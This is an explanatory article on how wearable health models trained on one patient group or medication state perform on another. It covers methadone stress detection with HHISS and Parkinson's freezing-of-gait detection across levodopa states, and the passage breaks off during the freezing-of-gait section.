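# Training wearable health models on one patient group and using them on another

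## How a change of patient or medication can break a wearable model

A wearable health model is a computer program that estimates something about a person's health from a sensor on the body. It may detect stress from a wristband, identify moments when a person with Parkinson's disease cannot step forward, or warn that blood glucose is about to fall too low. To train a model, developers record a group of people, note what was happening at each moment, and run a learning algorithm that searches the recordings for patterns that go with the notes. The finished model therefore depends heavily on who took part.

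The people whose data trains a model often differ from those who will later wear the device. Patients are harder to record than healthy volunteers. For example, Xiao, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Human Heterogeneity Invariant Stress Sensing*, describe ethical, logistical and recruitment barriers to collecting enough data from people with opioid addiction. A patient's recordings can also be quite different before and after a dose of medication.

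A clinical subgroup is a set of people who share a diagnosis, a severity level or a treatment state. A control group consists of people without the condition under study, recorded with the same protocol. The medication state of a recording is ON (or post-dose) if the drug was acting and OFF (or pre-dose) if it had worn off. A distribution shift is any difference between the data used to train a model and the data it is later applied to.

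A wearable model can lose accuracy on new data even when neither illness nor medication is involved. In *The Impact of Domain Shift on Predicting Perceived Sleep Quality from Wearables* (2025), a model's accuracy fell by up to 18.54 percentage points on a second dataset, although the two datasets had similar devices, regions and participants.

### From sensor to prediction

The stress detector of Xiao and colleagues illustrates the usual steps. Participants wore the Empatica E4, a research wristband with four sensors. An accelerometer measures motion. A photoplethysmograph tracks the pulse by shining light into the skin and measuring changes in the light that returns. Electrodes measure skin conductance, which rises with sweating, and a thermometer measures skin temperature.

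After filtering out noise, the team cut the signals into 30-second windows, each starting 15 seconds after the one before. Longer windows give steadier measurements but slower detection. The team summarized each window as 340 features, such as the lowest skin temperature or the number of peaks in heart rate. They used each person's first three calm windows as a baseline and expressed later windows as changes from it.

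The task determined the label of each training window. Windows from a calming video, simple counting and everyday questions counted as non-stress. Windows from a distressing video, a Stroop task (a test of attention under conflicting cues), a painful memory and the Trier Social Stress Test (a speech and mental arithmetic in front of a panel) counted as stress. A participant who stayed calm during the speech therefore still has windows labeled "stress". The trained model predicts one of the two labels from a new window's features.

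Other systems process signals and obtain labels differently. Yang, Filtjens and colleagues (2024), in *Freezing of gait assessment with inertial measurement units and deep learning*, strapped five motion sensors to the pelvis and lower legs of Parkinson's patients and fed the raw signals to a neural network, with no hand-made features. A clinical expert labeled video frame by frame, and a second expert checked the labels. Leung, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), in *How data drift impacts the safety and interpretability of machine learning models*, computed 29 features from a glucose sensor that takes a reading every five minutes. The label, whether glucose dropped below 70 mg/dL within the next hour, came from the same sensor.

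### Scoring the predictions

Accuracy, the share of predictions that are right, is misleading when events are rare. In Leung and colleagues' test set, only 4.68% of samples preceded a low, so a model that never gave a warning would be right about 95% of the time. Researchers in this field mostly use four other scores.

- Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rates of the classes, so with two classes guessing earns 0.5.
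- The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed events and false alarms; its formula is TP / (TP + ½(FP + FN)), where TP counts events caught, FP false alarms and FN misses.
- AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the model ranks a true case above a non-case, and 0.5 is guessing.
- The intraclass correlation, or ICC, expresses how well two measurements of the same people agree, and 1 is perfect.

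A model with a high AUROC can still give many false alarms. The glucose model had an AUROC of 0.946. At its middle setting, it caught 89.6% of the lows and correctly gave no warning for 84.5% of the other samples. In 10,000 samples, 468 of them lows, it would give 419 correct warnings and about 1,477 false ones, so about 22% of its warnings would be correct.

The ICC has a different weakness because it does not measure when episodes occur. Yang and colleagues constructed a simple example in which a model predicted the right number of freezing episodes and the right total time frozen, but put most of the episodes at the wrong times. The ICC was a perfect 1, although only one of the three predicted episodes overlapped a real one by more than half. An ICC can therefore support a claim about how severe a patient's freezing is, but it cannot show that a device would react at the right moment.

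### Three kinds of shift

Leung and colleagues separate three things that can change after training: P(X), the distribution of the features X; P(Y), how common each label Y is; and P(Y|X), the probability of a label given the features. They had changes over time in mind, but the definitions apply equally well to a move from one patient group to another. In plain terms, the three changes are signal shift (usually called covariate shift in the technical literature), frequency shift (label or prior probability shift) and link shift (concept shift or drift).

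Beta-blockers, which reduce the effect of adrenaline on the heart, produce a signal shift. In *The effect of beta-adrenergic blockade on inflammatory and cardiovascular responses*, Steptoe, Ronaldson and colleagues (2018) gave healthy young volunteers the beta-blocker propranolol or a placebo for seven days, then had them do a speech, a tracing task and mental arithmetic. Resting heart rate averaged about 61 beats a minute in men and 62 in women on the drug, compared with 67 and 72 on placebo. Heart rate rose by a similar amount in both groups under stress, so it remained lower in the propranolol group.

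Levodopa, the main drug for Parkinson's disease, changes how often patients have freezing of gait, brief episodes in which they mean to walk but their feet do not move forward. In the walking and turning tests of Yang and colleagues, twelve patients were frozen for 27.4% of the recorded time when off the drug (OFF), with 205 episodes, and for 12.5% when on it (ON), with 77 episodes. Nóbrega, Rocon and colleagues (2023), in *A Novel Physical Mobility Task to Assess Freezers in Parkinson's Disease*, counted 125 episodes OFF and 19 ON in ten patients. Both teams always recorded OFF first, so some of the drop could come from practice. Patients also respond differently to the drug. Landes, Glover and colleagues (2022), in *Levodopa ONOFF-state freezing of gait*, studied 62 patients with freezing, of whom 36 froze only when OFF and 26 froze in both states.

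A change in how often patients freeze can make a detector's alarms less reliable, even if the detector and the patients' movements during an episode stay the same. Suppose a detector catches 80% of frozen moments and raises a false alarm in 20% of the others, in both medication states. If patients are frozen 27.4% of the time, 60% of its alarms are correct, but if they are frozen 12.5% of the time, only 36% are.

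Methadone, a long-acting opioid that patients in addiction treatment take daily, is the usual example of a link shift. Xiao and colleagues expect it to blunt the body's stress response in people tested soon after a dose. If so, a window of data with little sweating and a steady pulse would indicate calm before the dose but might well indicate stress after it.

It is unclear how much opioids blunt the stress responses that a wristband measures. Massaccesi, Willeit and colleagues (2022), in *Opioid-blunted cortisol response to stress is associated with increased negative mood*, gave 80 healthy women morphine or a placebo before the Trier test. Morphine suppressed the rise in cortisol, a stress hormone that wristbands do not measure, but had no significant effect on heart rate. In *Reliable variability in subjective responses to parenteral hydromorphone administration*, hydromorphone, another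 opioid, lowered heart rate by about five beats a minute, which is a signal shift. None of these volunteers took methadone daily, so the link shift is plausible but not established in patients who do.

Propranolol also provides the better-documented example of a link shift. Andrews and Pruessner (2013), in *The Combined Propranolol/TSST Paradigm*, gave 30 healthy men a single tablet of propranolol or placebo one hour before the Trier test. Heart rate rose on placebo and stayed roughly flat on propranolol, but self-reported stress did not differ significantly between the groups. In a trial in Parkinson's patients, *Propranolol Reduces Parkinson's Tremor and Inhibits Tremor-Related Activity in the Motor Cortex*, mental effort likewise raised heart rate on placebo but not on propranolol, although pupils widened in both conditions. Those patients also rated the propranolol session as less stressful,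 so some of the flatter heart rate may reflect lower stress. The week-long trial, by contrast, had found only a lower level. The type of shift evidently depends on the dose, its timing and the patient as well as the drug.

Shifts also tend to occur together. *ADAPTOOD* (Vavaroutas, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a heart model trained on young adults and then used on elderly patients with a different recording device. The link between a measurement and what it predicts can also change when no drug is involved. In *EmoPhone* (2026), a dataset of phone and wearable recordings from three waves of participants, the same amount of sleep went with quite different rates of reported stress from one wave to the next.

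### A heart-rate threshold that fails

An invented example shows the difference between a signal shift and a link shift. Five unmedicated people have resting heart rates from 64 to 77, and each gains 16 beats under stress. A developer who sees only these people can separate calm from stressed perfectly with the rule "79 or above means stress". The developer then applies the rule to two other groups of five. The first group takes a drug that lowers every reading by 10 beats, about the difference Steptoe and colleagues found between the women on propranolol and those on placebo. The second group takes a drug that also shrinks the rise under stress from 16 beats to 4.

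| Group | Heart rate at rest | Heart rate under stress | Stress caught by "79 or above" | Balanced accuracy | Stress caught by "8 or more above rest" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmedicated | 64, 68, 70, 73, 77 | 80, 84, 86, 89, 93 | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 5 of 5 |
| Drug lowers all readings | 54, 58, 60, 63, 67 | 70, 74, 76, 79, 83 | 2 of 5 | 0.7 | 5 of 5 |
| Drug also flattens the rise | 54, 58, 60, 63, 67 | 58, 62, 64, 67, 71 | 0 of 5 | 0.5 | 0 of 5 |

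The rule raises no false alarms in any row, but it stops detecting stress. A user who received no alert would have no way to tell whether they were calm or the rule had missed their stress.

Comparing each person's heart rate with their own resting rate, as in the last column, completely fixes the problem in the second row but doesn't help with the third. In theory, a cut-off of 3 beats per minute above rest would catch the people in the third row, but a person's heart rate varies by more than that even when they are sitting still.

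"Signal shift" is a somewhat loose term for this example. Strictly, a signal shift leaves the link between features and label unchanged. But a raw heart rate of 76 comes from a calm person in the first row's range and a stressed one in the second row, so that link has changed too. If the feature is the change from rest, nothing has changed. The kind of shift a drug causes therefore depends partly on which features the developer chose.

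### The train-by-test table

To measure the damage, an experimenter trains several models on different groups and tests each of them on the same people. With patients in two medication states and a control group, the design looks like this:

| Trained on | Tested on OFF recordings | Tested on ON recordings |
|---|---|---|
| OFF recordings | matched | cross-state |
| ON recordings | cross-state | matched |
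| Control group | control-trained | control-trained |
| Several groups or states together | pooled | pooled |

Matched training uses data from the same subgroup or medication state as the test, but from different people. Cross-state training uses data from the other medication state. A control-trained model is trained only on data from the control group, sometimes with domain generalisation, a family of training methods meant to make models work on groups absent from the training data. Pooled training mixes subgroups or states. A test is in-distribution if the model was trained on the same kind of data, and out-of-distribution if it wasn't.

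The heart-rate example provides values for most of the table. Suppose the unmedicated people represent OFF, the medicated people in the second row represent ON, and each model is tested on new people with the same readings. Matched training then scores 1.0 in both columns. Cross-state training scores 0.7 in both. For example, the ideal threshold for the medicated group, 69, sets off false alarms in three of the five unmedicated people at rest. Pooled training must use one threshold for everybody. The best is 74, which scores 0.9 on each group, better than cross-state training but slightly worse than matched training.

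The loss from training on the wrong medication state is the gap in score between a model trained on that state and one trained on the matching state, when both are tested on the same recordings. One model's scores on two states don't measure this loss. If a model trained on OFF recordings scores 0.80 on OFF and 0.70 on ON, the ON recordings may just be harder to interpret, and a model trained on ON recordings might do no better on them.

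Healthy people can be stressed, so it makes sense to train a stress detector on them. But they do not have freezing episodes, so a freezing detector trained only on healthy people would have no examples of what it is supposed to detect.

### Separate people, equal numbers

All of this assumes that nobody in the test data also appears in the training data. It is easy to break this rule by accident, because splitting windows at random puts neighbouring moments from one person in both sets, as *Take it Personally* (2026) warns for emotion detection from pulse signals. If the windows overlap by half, like those of the stress detector above, the two sets would even share some of the same seconds of recording.

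A deeper problem is that sensor data identify people. *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* compares them to "digital fingerprints". In *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, a classifier trained on some of each child's movements identified which child had made the others with 100% accuracy. Little explains in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* that a complex model can exploit the link between identity and diagnosis to get an unrealistically high score. Such a model identifies the patient and outputs the diagnosis it learned for them, which doesn't work for patients who weren't in its training data.

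*Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) estimates the effect in voice recordings used to study Parkinson's disease. AUROC was 0.892 when one person's recordings could appear in both the training and test sets, and 0.693 when they could not. The estimated difference of 0.200 has a wide confidence interval, from 0.087 to 0.330, and some test groups contained only one or two healthy people. Even a gap of 0.087 would be enough to obscure many of the differences that a train-by-test experiment is meant to detect.

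The common remedy is leave-one-subject-out testing. With twelve patients, Yang and colleagues trained on eleven and tested on the twelfth, repeated this for each patient and averaged the results. When the same people supply both ON and OFF recordings, the training set must exclude both of the test patient's recordings. Otherwise, a model trained on one state and tested on the other has an unfair advantage, because its training data include the test patient. The methadone data carry this risk because four of Xiao and colleagues' 25 patients came for both a pre-dose and a post-dose session, one to three months apart, and the team treated the visits as independent.

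Testing a model on people who were left out of its training does not by itself show whether it will work on a different kind of patient. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, argue that test data should differ from training data in the same ways that data from clinical use will. Leaving out one healthy volunteer at a time tests how well a model works on another healthy volunteer, but a model meant for patients on methadone needs to be tested on patients on methadone.

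The last requirement is that the rows of the table draw on equally many people. Xiao and colleagues had 46 controls but only 14 pre-dose and 15 post-dose sessions. If a control-trained model beats a pre-dose one on such data, the reason could be that healthy people make good training material, or merely that there were three times as many of them. Drawing 14 controls at random, training on those, and repeating the draw many times would separate the two explanations. Pooled training needs the same care: seven people from each of two groups against fourteen from one, since adding the groups together also doubles the data. (How best to divide a fixed recording budget among groups is a further problem, with formulas of its own.)

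Two datasets can include the same number of patients but different amounts of data. Yang and colleagues recorded 46 minutes OFF medication and 35 minutes ON medication from almost the same patients, and the OFF recordings contained nearly three times as many freezing episodes. A model trained on the OFF recordings had far more examples of freezing to learn from, regardless of how the drug affected patients' movement.

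## Stress detection before and after a methadone dose

Xiao and colleagues trained stress detectors on three groups: healthy controls, patients who had not yet taken their daily methadone, and patients who had. They tested each detector on all three groups and concluded that "extensive disease-condition data is not essential" for a detector that works on patients, because a varied group of healthy people can supply the training data. If so, developers could skip the hardest part of recruitment. The results support this conclusion much better for patients after a dose than before one.

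An oral dose of methadone takes 30 to 45 minutes to act. Its effect is long-lasting, so the previous day's dose is usually wearing off but still present when a patient takes the next one.

All participants did the calm tasks before the stressful ones, so anything that drifts during a session, such as skin temperature under the wristband, is correlated with the stress label. Because the order was the same in all three groups, a model that relied on this drift would work on all of them, and transfer between groups would look easier than it is.

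### How the three groups differ

Before training any model, the team compared the groups on each of the 340 features, separately for calm and stressful tasks. They counted a feature as different if its p-value was below 0.05, which happens in 5% of comparisons when there is no real difference.

| Comparison | Features that differ in calm tasks | In stressful tasks | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls and pre-dose patients | 46 | 40 | 17 |
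| Controls and post-dose patients | 14 | 11 | 5 |
| Pre-dose and post-dose patients | 5 | 12 | 1 |

With 340 features, chance alone would produce about 17 differences in each of the first two columns, and the paper reports no correction for this. Only the counts comparing controls with pre-dose patients are clearly higher than that. The table is good evidence that pre-dose patients differ from healthy people, but weak evidence that post-dose patients differ from either group. With only 14 and 15 patient sessions, the study could also have missed real differences.

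Patients resemble the controls after a methadone dose but differ from them before it, even during calm tasks. This suggests that the main problem is not methadone blunting the stress response, since that should make patients more unusual after a dose. Methadone prevents withdrawal symptoms, so the pre-dose difference may come from mild withdrawal as the previous dose wears off.

Only one feature, the number of brief rises in skin conductance, differed between pre-dose and post-dose patients in both calm and stressful tasks. On the team's scale, it was 2.65 lower after the dose in calm tasks and 2.61 lower in stressful ones. A drop of nearly the same size in both is a signal shift. This feature shows no sign of the link shift that the team expected, but one feature can't rule it out, particularly since most patients were in only one of the two groups.

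Discarding every feature that differed between groups made stress detection in patients slightly less accurate. A model trained on controls using only the 257 features that showed no significant difference in any comparison had a balanced accuracy of 0.628 on pre-dose patients and 0.685 on post-dose patients, compared with 0.654 and 0.688 for a model with all the features. A feature whose level differs between groups can still help detect stress, and one with the same average in two groups can respond to stress differently in each.

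### Training for people the model has never met

Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), reduces the average error over all training windows. It does not check whether a pattern holds for each person, so the model may rely on patterns that work for most participants but fail for the rest.

Domain generalisation methods divide the training data into "domains" and favor patterns that work in all of them. Xiao and colleagues treated each participant as a domain. Suppose a model's error is 0.2 on one person, 0.4 on another and 0.6 on a third. ERM trains the model to lower the average error. As *EmoPhone* defines them, GroupDRO trains it to lower the largest error, 0.6, and V-REx adds a penalty for variation among the three errors. MLDG repeatedly sets some domains aside during training and favors changes to the model that also improve its performance on those domains.

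Xiao and colleagues based HHISS (Human Heterogeneity Invariant Stress Sensing) on invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019. IRM treats a network as two parts, one that turns the features into an internal summary and one that makes a decision from that summary. It favors summaries for which the same decision rule is best for every person.

In a simple invented example, the decision rule is a single number w, which the model multiplies by its input. Each person's error is (w − b)², where b is the best value of w for that person.

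- If the input is the rise in skin conductance, b is 1 for both of two training participants, so w = 1 is ideal for both.
- If the input is the drop in skin temperature, b is 2 for one person and 0.5 for the other. Ordinary training settles in the middle, at w = 1.25.

At w = 1.25, the slope of the error is −1.5 for one person and +1.5 for the other. The two slopes cancel, so ordinary training leaves w unchanged. IRM instead adds the sizes of the slopes and uses the total, 3, as a penalty. The penalty is zero when the network uses skin conductance with w = 1, so IRM pushes the network toward skin conductance.

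If both participants in the example are healthy, IRM cannot determine from their data whether methadone changes the link between skin conductance and stress. It would favor skin conductance even if patients' skin conductance responded to stress quite differently. A model trained on controls can learn to ignore only those differences between people that occur among the controls.

Xiao and colleagues argue that a varied control group includes some people who resemble patients. For example, opioid medication can increase sweating, and some healthy people also sweat heavily. Ordinary training tends to give these people little weight because there are few of them, so the method aims to keep the majority's data from determining what information the network retains.

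### How HHISS works

1. The algorithm trains a small four-layer network with IRM.
2. For each training participant separately, it scores every weight in the network (a weight is one of the numbers that training adjusts). The score is the size of the weight multiplied by the size of the slope of that person's error with respect to it. A high score means that the weight matters for this person. The half of the weights with the lowest scores are marked for removal, which produces a "mask" of ones and zeros.
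3. It compares the masks and keeps only the weights that every mask keeps. All others become zero.
4. It retrains the network and lets the zeroed weights grow back until the model's performance passes 70%. It then returns to the scoring step, for 50 rounds in all.
5. During retraining, it uses the graded outputs of the original IRM network as extra labels. If that network gave a window a 0.7 probability of stress, the new network learns from the 0.7 as well as from the plain label "stress". Xiao and colleagues use these softer labels to reduce overfitting, in which a model learns accidental details of a small dataset.

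The retraining steps minimize a sum of three terms:

Loss = CE(y, ŷ) + 0.3 × Σᵢ ‖∇w Rᵢ‖ + 0.5 × CE(ŷ₀, ŷ)

CE is cross-entropy, which measures how far a prediction is from its target. Here ŷ is the new network's prediction, and its target is the true label y in the first term and the original network's output ŷ₀ in the last. The middle term is the IRM penalty, where Rᵢ is the error on person i and ∇w is the slope of that error with respect to the decision rule.

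Comparing the masks is the new idea. When the team removed weights using everyone's data at once, a few people with steep slopes largely determined which weights survived. With separate masks, a weight survives only if every participant's mask keeps it. For example, if three people's masks keep weights {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {1, 3, 5}, only weight 1 survives.

A weight survived pruning only if the masks for all 32 people kept it. About 30% of the weights survived at first and about 40% in later rounds, close to the maximum of 50%. If each mask had kept a random half of the weights, fewer than one in a billion would have survived, so the network evidently used much the same weights for all of the healthy participants. When the team removed parts of the method one at a time, accuracy fell most without the person-by-person pruning.

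### Results on controls and patients

The team trained the control model on 32 controls and tested it on the other 14. Because there were so few patients, they used five-fold cross-validation for the patient models. They divided the group into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, then repeated this until each part had been used for testing. Each pre-dose model was trained on 11 or 12 sessions and each post-dose model on 12. The table gives balanced accuracy.

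| Trained on | Method | Tested on controls | Tested on pre-dose | Tested on post-dose | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | HHISS | 0.837 | 0.718 | 0.782 | 0.779 |
| Controls | ERM | 0.767 | 0.654 | 0.688 | 0.703 |
| Pre-dose patients | HHISS | 0.788 | 0.801 | 0.768 | 0.786 |
| Pre-dose patients | ERM | 0.708 | 0.745 | 0.626 | 0.693 |
| Post-dose patients | HHISS | 0.802 | 0.698 | 0.815 | 0.772 |
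| Post-dose patients | ERM | 0.740 | 0.607 | 0.716 | 0.688 |

Training on the other medication state lowers scores on pre-dose patients by 10 points with HHISS (from 0.801 to 0.698) and by 14 with ERM. On post-dose patients, scores fall by 5 points with HHISS and 9 with ERM. HHISS therefore reduces the loss but does not remove it. It also scores 6 to 14 points higher than ERM in all nine combinations of training and test group.

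Xiao and colleagues infer that pre-dose and post-dose patients differ more from each other than either group does from controls. The ERM results fit this inference. With HHISS, however, a model trained on pre-dose patients loses about as much on controls (5.0 points compared with a model trained on controls) as on post-dose patients (4.7 points compared with a model trained on post-dose patients). Only the model trained on post-dose patients loses clearly more on pre-dose patients than on controls.

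### Are healthy controls enough?

Control data is useful when a developer has no patient recordings from the medication state in which the detector will be used. On pre-dose patients, an HHISS model trained on controls scores 0.718, and one trained on post-dose patients scores 0.698. On post-dose patients, the model trained on controls scores 0.782, and one trained on pre-dose patients scores 0.768. The advantage of training on controls is 1 to 2 points with HHISS and 5 to 6 points with ERM. The team tried twelve training methods in all. Training on controls beat training on patients in the other medication state with all twelve methods when tested on post-dose patients, and with nearly all when tested on pre-dose patients. The twelve results are not independent, since they come from the same people, but the pattern does not depend on one particular algorithm.

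Matched training did better still, beating control training by 8 points on pre-dose patients and by 3 on post-dose patients. On pre-dose patients, it did better with all twelve methods. Ordinary ERM trained on 11 or 12 pre-dose sessions scored 0.745, higher than HHISS trained on 32 controls. The advantage was less clear on post-dose patients, where several methods did as well or slightly better with control training. Healthy people's data was therefore nearly as useful as patients' data for detecting stress after a dose, but not before one.

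A clinic might also want one detector that works at any time of day. Averaged over the two patient groups, HHISS scores 0.750 when trained on controls, 0.757 when trained on post-dose patients and 0.785 when trained on pre-dose patients. Pre-dose training beats control training on this average with nine of the twelve methods, even though it uses recordings of only about a dozen patients, compared with 32 healthy controls. These results contradict the paper's statement that control data give "superior accuracy across all distributions".

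#### Diversity or numbers

Xiao and colleagues attribute the controls' advantage on the missing state to the group's diversity. When they plotted each participant's average features in two dimensions, the controls were more spread out than either patient group. But they acknowledge that a larger group naturally looks more varied. The control model was trained on nearly three times as many people as each patient model, and the paper reports no run with only 11 or 12 controls. Training on fewer people usually lowers accuracy, and if it did here, such a run would weaken the case for controls. Their advantage is only 1 to 2 points, so even a small drop would reverse the result.

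The team had recordings from controls and from patients in both medication states, but the paper also reports no model trained on all of them together, or on both patient groups without the controls. A developer would probably try the combined data first. The team argues that collecting labeled data from every medication state is infeasible. That is a reason to want a method that works without such data, but it doesn't show how much accuracy developers lose by not using the patient data they can get.

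#### Four patients in both groups

For the four patients who came both before and after a dose, the same model may have been trained on one visit and tested on the other. The team tested models trained on post-dose patients on all the pre-dose participants, and vice versa, and the paper describes no step that removes a test patient's other visit from the training data. Without such a step, each of these four patients would be in the training data for four of the five models tested on their other visit.

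If this overlap raised these four patients' cross-state scores by 10 points whenever it occurred, the average over the 14 pre-dose sessions would be about 2.3 points too high (10 × 4/14 × 4/5). Correcting for it would roughly double the controls' advantage on pre-dose patients, from 2 points to more than 4. The true effect could be much smaller, partly because the team measured each feature as a change from the person's baseline that day, which removes some of the information that identifies a person. The unequal group sizes and the overlap therefore bias the comparison in opposite directions, and the published figures are not enough to tell which bias is larger.

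#### Uncertainty in the scores

The paper gives no confidence intervals for these scores. If they are averages over sessions, a 28-point change in one pre-dose patient's score would erase the 2-point advantage of control training. A later paper by four of the same researchers, *RETRACE* (Xiao, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), gives a sense of the likely uncertainty. It compared methods for detecting opioid craving on ten patients, and its own method was 9.9 points more accurate than IRM, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 18.8 points. A gap of 1 or 2 points on 14 or 15 sessions is well within uncertainty of that size, but the 8-point advantage of matched training on pre-dose patients is harder to dismiss.

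The choice of network also affects accuracy more than the choice between training on controls and training on patients in the other medication state. When the team replaced the four-layer network with a convolutional one, the accuracy of the control-trained HHISS model rose from 0.718 to 0.745 on pre-dose patients and fell from 0.782 to 0.768 on post-dose patients. With an attention network, its accuracy was only 0.635 on pre-dose patients and 0.671 on post-dose patients, although it was still 0.792 on controls.

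Patient data may also have influenced the control-trained model indirectly. The team compared pruning amounts by mean accuracy on the test controls and both patient groups. Removing 50% of the weights worked best for HHISS, and the main experiments use that setting. The paper does not describe separate data for choosing such settings. If the team chose the amount from this comparison, the model's scores on patients are somewhat too high, and a developer with no patient recordings could not have chosen it the same way.

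### Adding healthy people from another laboratory

If the benefit comes from diversity among healthy people, adding controls from elsewhere should also help. The team tested this with WESAD, a public dataset of 15 people who wore the same model of wristband in another laboratory. Its calm task was reading neutral material, and its stressful tasks were public speaking and mental arithmetic. The table shows the balanced accuracy of HHISS.

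| Trained on | Tested on controls | Tested on pre-dose | Tested on post-dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 controls | 0.837 | 0.718 | 0.782 |
| 12 people from WESAD | 0.820 | 0.632 | 0.702 |
| Both together | 0.857 | 0.691 | 0.771 |

The additional people improved accuracy on controls by 2 points but reduced it by 3 points on pre-dose patients and 1 point on post-dose patients. The losses were larger with ERM, at 5 and 2 points. All twelve methods became less accurate on both patient groups. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that more variety among healthy participants makes a model work better on patients.

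Xiao and colleagues attribute the fall to mismatched distributions. The tasks may be one source of the mismatch. WESAD participants read during the calm period and spoke during the stressful one, so signals associated with speaking are also associated with the stress label. In the team's own protocol, people also spoke during calm tasks, for instance to answer everyday questions. A model trained on both datasets would then learn partly conflicting associations between speech and stress.

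Liu and Ning (2026), in *Electrodermal Activity (EDA) for Stress Detection*, came to a compatible conclusion from a broader benchmark of skin-conductance data. They held out each of five datasets in turn and trained on one, two or all four of the others. Consistent protocols and realistic recording conditions mattered more than simply adding data together. (Why an additional dataset can reduce accuracy is a general problem that also affects the choice of whom to record.)

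High accuracy within one dataset is also a poor predictor of how well a model will do on patients. The team applied HHISS to a leading WESAD model that uses only the pulse signal. The model reached 0.933 on WESAD participants left out of the training, but 0.545 on the team's controls, 0.667 on pre-dose patients and 0.579 on post-dose patients. It was close to guessing on the controls even though they were healthy, like the WESAD participants, so most of this loss must come from differences between laboratories, tasks and recordings, not from opioid use.

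The number of sensors probably contributed. In the main experiments, which used four sensors, removing the accelerometer slightly improved accuracy on controls but clearly reduced it on both patient groups. The team suggests that patients and controls move in similar ways under stress even where their other signals differ. If so, a developer who tested only on healthy people might remove the sensor that is most useful for patients.

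### Outside the laboratory

The HHISS model was trained on controls in the laboratory but also has to work in daily life, so the team first tested it on a public driving dataset of 13 drives by 10 drivers. An observer in the back seat rated the drivers' stress, and parking served as the calm condition. Accuracy was about 74%.

They then ran two field tests without restricting what people did. One used a public dataset of about 172 hours of labeled recordings from 15 nurses, who reported stress after their shifts. HHISS scored 0.618 and ERM 0.570. The nurses were not patients, so this result reflects the move from laboratory to workplace, which alone lowered the model's score from 0.837 on controls most of the way to chance.

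For the other field test, the team recruited two new patients with opioid addiction. One wore a newer version of the wristband for two days and the other for three. The device prompted them at 8 a.m., 1 p.m. and 6 p.m. to report whether they had felt stressed in the previous two hours. HHISS scored 0.727 and ERM 0.516. The gap is large, but three prompts a day over a total of five days yield at most 15 answers from only two people.

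This test was also meant to show whether accuracy changes over the day as methadone wears off. The two patients usually took their dose in the morning and reported more stress in the evening. Balanced accuracy was 63.3% in the morning, 72.1% at noon and 69.3% in the evening. Although the morning figure is the lowest, the paper's text describes the evening as the worst time and attributes this to greater physiological variability then. There were too few answers for either pattern to be good evidence about methadone.

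The overall score of 72.7% is higher than the score for any of the three times of day. This can happen if a model predicts stress more often in the evening, when stress is more common, because distinguishing evenings from mornings then raises the overall score. The scores within each time of day better measure whether the model can distinguish a stressful evening from a calm one.

### A successor that adapts to the person

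All versions of HHISS look for signals that mean the same thing in everyone. *RETRACE* instead assumes, at least for craving, that the same bodily response can have different meanings in different people. It argues that domain generalisation methods typically assume one shared link between signals and labels, which may not hold when those meanings differ.

The argument is weaker for stress than for craving. In the *RETRACE* data, 200 of 303 features changed significantly under stress after correction for multiple comparisons, but only 10 changed with craving, and nine of those also changed under stress. This widespread response to stress helps explain why detectors trained on controls scored well above chance on patients in the laboratory. However, the analysis did not test whether the response was equally strong in patients and controls.

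*RETRACE* gives the model information about each person in advance. One version uses how the person's heart rate recovers after a stressful task, and the other uses a numerical summary of how the person describes one good and one bad memory. The network adjusts how much weight it gives each feature based on this information, so two people with identical readings can receive different predictions. The model needs no craving labels from a new user.

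On ten patients, the heart-rate version detected craving with an accuracy of 0.721. IRM reached 0.619, V-REx 0.623 and GroupDRO 0.609. All three beat an ordinary neural network (0.581), but none beat XGBoost (0.638), a standard method based on decision trees. Personal information seems to help, but not all of the gain comes from using the right person's information. With another participant's heart-rate information, the model's accuracy was still 0.662, compared with 0.607 without any.

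Domain generalisation has also done poorly on a larger scale. *GLOBEM* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested eight such methods for detecting depression from phone and wearable data, using more than 500 users at two institutions. Across datasets, the methods were barely better than always guessing the more common class. A new algorithm by the same team did better, but they called its overall advantage incremental. In the methadone study, IRM alone, when trained on controls, improved on ERM by only about 2 points on each patient group. HHISS improved on ERM by 6 and 9 points, so most of its benefit came from what it adds to IRM. No other team has reported whether that benefit holds on different patients.

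Unlike the earlier study, *RETRACE* uses the four patients with two visits only for training, which removes the overlap between training and test data. It also trains the part of the network that learns about stress on all 50 controls and every patient except the one being tested, rather than on controls alone. Removing this part lowered the accuracy of craving detection from 0.721 to 0.660. *RETRACE* does not report a version that learned about stress from the controls only, so the value of adding patients to healthy people's data is unmeasured. The main results also combine pre-dose and post-dose sessions, and neither study reports a model that receives the time since the last dose as an input, although a methadone clinic would know it.

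## Freezing of gait with and without Parkinson's medication

Parkinson's researchers can record the same patient without medication and again after a dose, often on the same day. This isolates the effect of medication state better than the methadone study, in which most patients came for only one session. Models that detect freezing of gait as it happens lose little accuracy when their training data come from the other medication state. Models that predict a freeze before it starts can lose much more, as can models trained on a different walking task. But the cross-state tests involved only 11 or 12 patients each, too few to rule out a moderate loss.

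### Levodopa and the ON and OFF states

Parkinson's disease destroys brain cells that produce dopamine, a chemical messenger that helps control movement. The brain converts the drug levodopa into dopamine, so a dose eases slowness and stiffness until it wears off a few hours later. Levodopa also changes tremor and the brain's electrical activity, which other models are used to measure.

Laboratories usually define the OFF and ON states by the time since the last dose. Yang and colleagues recorded patients OFF about 12 hours after their last dose and ON at least one hour after a dose. *Detecting Freezing of Gait in Parkinson Disease Using Multiple Wearable Sensors Sets* (Cordillet, Drapier and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned study of 18 patients with the same 12-hour rule for OFF. For ON, patients judge when the drug is working best, typically one to two hours after a dose. Neither protocol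 covers the hours when the drug is wearing off, although a device worn all day would have to work then too.

According to *What is new in Freezing of Gait?*, around 80% of people with Parkinson's experience freezing, typically when they start walking, turn or enter a narrow space. *Breaking the Freeze* describes three forms of freezing. In the most common form, the legs tremble. In another, they make other ineffective movements, such as shuffling, and in the akinetic form they don't visibly move. A single episode can include all three.

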